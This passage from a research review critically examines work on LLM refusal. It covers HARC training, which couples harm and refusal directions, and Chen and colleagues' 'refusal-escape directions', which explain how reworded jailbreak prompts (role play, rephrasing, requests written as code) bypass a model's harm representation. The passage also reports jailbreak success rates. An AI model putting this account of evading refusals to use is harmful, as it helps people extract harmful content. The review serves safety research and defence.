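The title's claim that these are failures of action therefore fits Qwen better than Gemma, although the model does not necessarily make the same errors as the classifier. In Qwen, most of the remaining prompts did not produce a refusal even when the signal was artificially strengthened.

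### Training a model to link harm and refusal

*HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) measured harm and refusal directions in the reply as well as the prompt, averaging hidden states over the reply's first 32 tokens. Its response harm direction runs from harmless replies to harmful ones, and its response refusal direction runs from harmful replies to refusals. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt and response directions for the same concept were similar, while the harm directions were nearly orthogonal to the refusal directions.

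The study then measured three kinds of reworded harmful prompts that the model had answered:

| Kind of prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | High | Low | High |
| Rephrased request | Low | High | High |
| Request written as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The role-play prompts fit the idea that the model represents a request as harmful but still answers it. The rephrased requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them despite a high refusal signal. The harm signal was low in two of the three kinds of prompt. If the model doesn't represent such prompts as harmful, the sensitivity definition doesn't cover them.

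*HARC* concludes from the last column that models recognise harmful content while they write it. But the study measured each kind of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, which makes high values more likely. The harm signal may also reflect the subject of the text, since the response harm direction comes from comparing replies to different requests.

The training method, also called HARC, aims to make both prompt signals high for harmful prompts. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the hidden state at the instruction's last token, and p_ref the corresponding value for refusal at the end of the chat format. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

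max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a margin. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive signal. Similar terms apply to the reply. A further term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and another keeps its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

Despite the method's name, this loss doesn't make refusal depend on harm. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if p_harm falls to 0.5 or rises to 0.9. The two terms share only the label of the prompt. Training did make the harm and refusal directions more similar in the trained layers and later layers. But the directions belong to different tokens, so their similarity doesn't show that one signal causes the other. Ablating the harm signal in the trained model and counting refusals would test whether refusal depends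 on that signal.

The table compares the original models with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the refusal-training term.

| Model and training | Reworded harmful prompts answered (four kinds) | Harmful requests written as code answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
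| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop in answered harmful prompts. HARC's main advantage is that it also made the models refuse fewer harmless prompts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling terms, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves replies to harmless prompts.

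Requests written as code improved least. *HARC* attributes this to their hidden states being nearly orthogonal to both directions, which gives the loss little signal to amplify. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the training.

### Refusal-escape directions

These studies compare directions estimated from labelled prompts. Chen and colleagues instead ask whether a small change to a harmful prompt can alter refusal while leaving the model's reading of harm unchanged to first order. Let Y be the target-behaviour direction and G = JᵀY its pull-back to the input. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of G after subtracting its projection onto the harmful-semantics subspace U(X):

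R = G − P_U G

A small change ΔX alters the target behaviour by about ⟨ΔX, G⟩. A harm-preserving change is orthogonal to U(X), so ⟨ΔX, P_U G⟩ is zero and the effect is about ⟨ΔX, R⟩. Among harm-preserving changes of a given size, a step along R moves the model furthest towards answering. For example, if U(X) is the line spanned by (1, 0) and G = (3, 4), then R = (0, 4). To first order, a step of 0.1 along the second axis raises the target behaviour by 0.4 and leaves the harm reading unchanged.

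If R were zero for every harmful prompt, no small harm-preserving change could affect refusal to first order. Chen and colleagues treat this as the ideal and any nonzero R as a structural weakness. But R is unlikely to be exactly zero in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, so its size matters more than whether it is zero. If G is 10 degrees from a one-dimensional harmful-semantics subspace, R is 17% as long as G. A step along R may also lead to embeddings that no text produces.

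### Experiments on five models

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Gemma-3-4B and 12B. For each model and each of five published rewriting methods, they collected 100 pairs, 2,500 in total. Each pair consists of a harmful prompt that the model refused and a reworded or extended version that it answered.

The judge model detected only refusals, so a harmless reply based on a misunderstanding of the request would count as an answer. In such cases, the tested model may not have represented the reworded prompt as harmful.

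The first experiment measured R at the refused prompt, before and after padding with rows of zeros where the reworded prompt has extra tokens. Before padding, R is zero by construction, and the nonzero contributions from the different parts of the model cancelled. After padding, R was nonzero, and the terminal source made the most stable and prominent contribution.

With padding, R is almost certain to be nonzero, because any sensitivity in the added rows counts towards R. R could stay at zero only if the model were insensitive to the added tokens and its sensitivity to the original tokens stayed on the same line.

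In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues followed the straight line from the padded prompt to the reworded one and looked for the earliest point at which the judge counted the reply as an answer. That point was often within the first 5% of the path in the two Qwen models, and typically between 20% and 60% in the other three. They conclude that very local changes can alter refusal in the Qwen models.

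However, 5% of the path can be a large change for the first layer. If an added token's embedding has a root mean square of 0.1, its row has a root mean square of 0.005 at 5% of the path. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and gains of 1, RMSNorm scales this up to 0.85, compared with almost 1 at the end of the path. The first attention block therefore already receives most of the added token's normal input.

Chen and colleagues then chose four points from the part of each path where the target behaviour was changing. At each point they computed the escape ratio

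⟨X′, R⟩ / ⟨X′, G⟩

where X′ is the direction of the path. The denominator is the rate at which the target behaviour changes, and the numerator is the part of this rate that R accounts for. The ratio was consistently close to 1 for all models and methods. They also computed the inner product of X′ with each kind of contribution to R. The terminal contributions were the most consistently positive, while those from normalisation, attention, the MLPs and residual addition varied more. They conclude that rewording a prompt mostly exploits a route to answering that bypasses the model's reading of harm.

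### Why the escape ratio is close to 1

For three of the five methods, the ratio follows from how Chen and colleagues set up the experiment. These methods keep the original request word for word and add text around it. The alignment procedure matches identical stretches of tokens first and pads the rest with zeros. As a result:

1. The rows for the original request are the same at both ends of the path, so X′ is zero there. It is nonzero only in the rows for added tokens.
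2. The reference subspace comes from the original request, so it is zero in the rows for added tokens.
3. X′ and the subspace therefore have no nonzero rows in common and are orthogonal, which means that ⟨X′, P_U G⟩ = 0.
4. Since G = P_U G + R, it follows that ⟨X′, G⟩ = ⟨X′, R⟩, and the ratio is exactly 1 wherever the denominator isn't zero.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the original request and the second represents the added text. The subspace is the line through (1, 0), and the path runs along (0, 2). If G = (5, 3), then R = (0, 3), and the inner products of G and R with (0, 2) are both 6. If G = (500, 3), both are still 6. The target behaviour is then far more sensitive to the request than to the added text. The ratio would be 1 even for a model with random weights.

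This is an inference from the published procedure, but Chen and colleagues present the ratio as an empirical result. Small deviations are possible if the added text changes how the model splits the request into tokens.

The other two methods rephrase the request, so their ratios could differ from 1. For these methods, a value close to 1 shows that the fixed reference line accounts for little of the change. But that line comes from the original prompt, and the true harm gradient may change direction as the prompt changes. Suppose refusal depends only on harm, but the current harm gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the reference line, which is about the highest value Shafran and Geva found for other concepts in most models. Projecting onto the line then captures 4% of G's squared length, and the other 96% counts as R. An outdated estimate of the harm direction can therefore make a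 method appear to bypass that direction.

### What a terminal source can mean

A model can have a nonzero terminal source even if its refusals depend only on harm, as the toy MLP block showed. An input change can also have a positive inner product with the terminal contribution and no effect on the target behaviour. This happens in the earlier one-step model with J = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] and the harm line through (1, 0) if Y is (1, −0.5), not scaled to length one. The model's outputs are x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂, so the target behaviour is x₁, the harm coordinate. The terminal source, (0, −0.5), and the leakage source, (0, 0.5), cancel, so R = 0. A change along (0, −1) has an inner product of 0.5 with the terminal contribution, but the leakage contributes −0.5, so the target behaviour stays the same.

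In Chen and colleagues' second experiment the target behaviour did change, so the contributions did not cancel completely. But the terminal contributions may be mostly positive simply because of how the points were chosen. If the propagated line, which covers all tokens, overlaps little with Y, which covers only the last one, the terminal source is nearly all of Y. Unless the pull-back greatly amplifies the small remainder of Y, the terminal contribution is nearly all of G. Its inner product with X′ would then be close to the rate at which the target behaviour moves towards answering. Chen and colleagues chose their points from the part of the path where the target signal rises, so this rate should be mostly positive whatever causes the refusals.

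One could test this explanation by repeating the calculation with random lines in place of the reference subspace. If the terminal contributions were just as consistently positive, they would provide little evidence about how the model uses its representation of harm.

### The safety–utility theorem

Chen and colleagues also ask whether training could eliminate refusal-escape directions. Normalisation, residual addition and the terminal source generally contribute to R, so the attention and MLP blocks would have to offset these contributions while still producing the model's replies to harmless prompts.

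In the theorem, a function E of the input represents the combined action of these blocks. E must equal some function E_h on a region of harmful inputs to eliminate R there, and another function E_b on a region of benign inputs to preserve the intended behaviour there. Both regions lie in a larger connected region Ω, on which all three functions are real-analytic. If E_h and E_b differ anywhere on Ω, no setting of the model's weights can meet both requirements.

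Like the earlier proof about the separate sources, this one extends zeros from an open region to all of Ω:

1. E − E_h is zero on the harmful region, so it is zero on all of Ω.
2. On the benign region, E therefore equals both E_h and E_b.
3. E_h − E_b is then zero on the benign region, and so on all of Ω, which contradicts the condition that the two functions differ.

The theorem rules out exact elimination under this condition, but not a useful reduction. For example, no real-analytic function can equal 0 for every x between 0 and 1 and also equal x between 2 and 3. But x / (1 + e^(−50(x − 1.5))) is real-analytic and comes within one ten-billionth of both targets. Chen and colleagues accept that practical defences may only need to push refusal-escape directions below some threshold, and they leave the trade-offs of doing so to future work.

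Even exact elimination may be possible for the prompts that people can type. A vocabulary is finite, so prompts of a given length are isolated points in embedding space. The theorem requires R to be zero throughout an open region, including the points between prompts. An analytic function can be zero at isolated points without being zero everywhere. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number but not between them.

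Chen and colleagues don't prove that real models meet the condition that E_h and E_b differ. They argue that it usually holds because the same blocks have to do different things in the two regions. But many different internal computations, not just one exact function E_b, could preserve good replies to benign prompts. A proof that safety must reduce usefulness would have to rule out all of them.

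The analyticity assumption also limits the theorem's scope. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends tokens to different sub-networks, the functions are analytic only within a region where the routing is fixed. If harmful and benign prompts use different routes, the proof doesn't connect them.

### Missing controls

Chen and colleagues propose a comparison with rewordings that the model still refuses as one of their controls, but it would need a different method. The escape ratio is 1 for any rewording that keeps the request word for word, so it can't distinguish the refused ones from the answered ones. The target-behaviour direction is the difference between an answered prompt and a refused one, so when the model refuses both, that difference is unrelated to answering. The comparison needs a direction that doesn't depend on the pair of prompts, which Chen and colleagues also call for.

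They also propose applying the same transformations to benign prompts. If wrapping a question about bread in extra text produced similar terminal contributions, those contributions would reflect the general effect of adding text.

The most direct control they propose is to suppress R, or one of its sources, and count how many reworded harmful prompts the model still answers. A drop in that number would be causal evidence that these directions affect whether the model answers such prompts, provided that it still answered harmless prompts and that suppressing random directions of the same size had less effect. HARC's training shows that changing the harm and refusal signals can reduce such answers, but it was not designed to suppress R. Measuring whether R shrinks during that training would connect the two lines of work.
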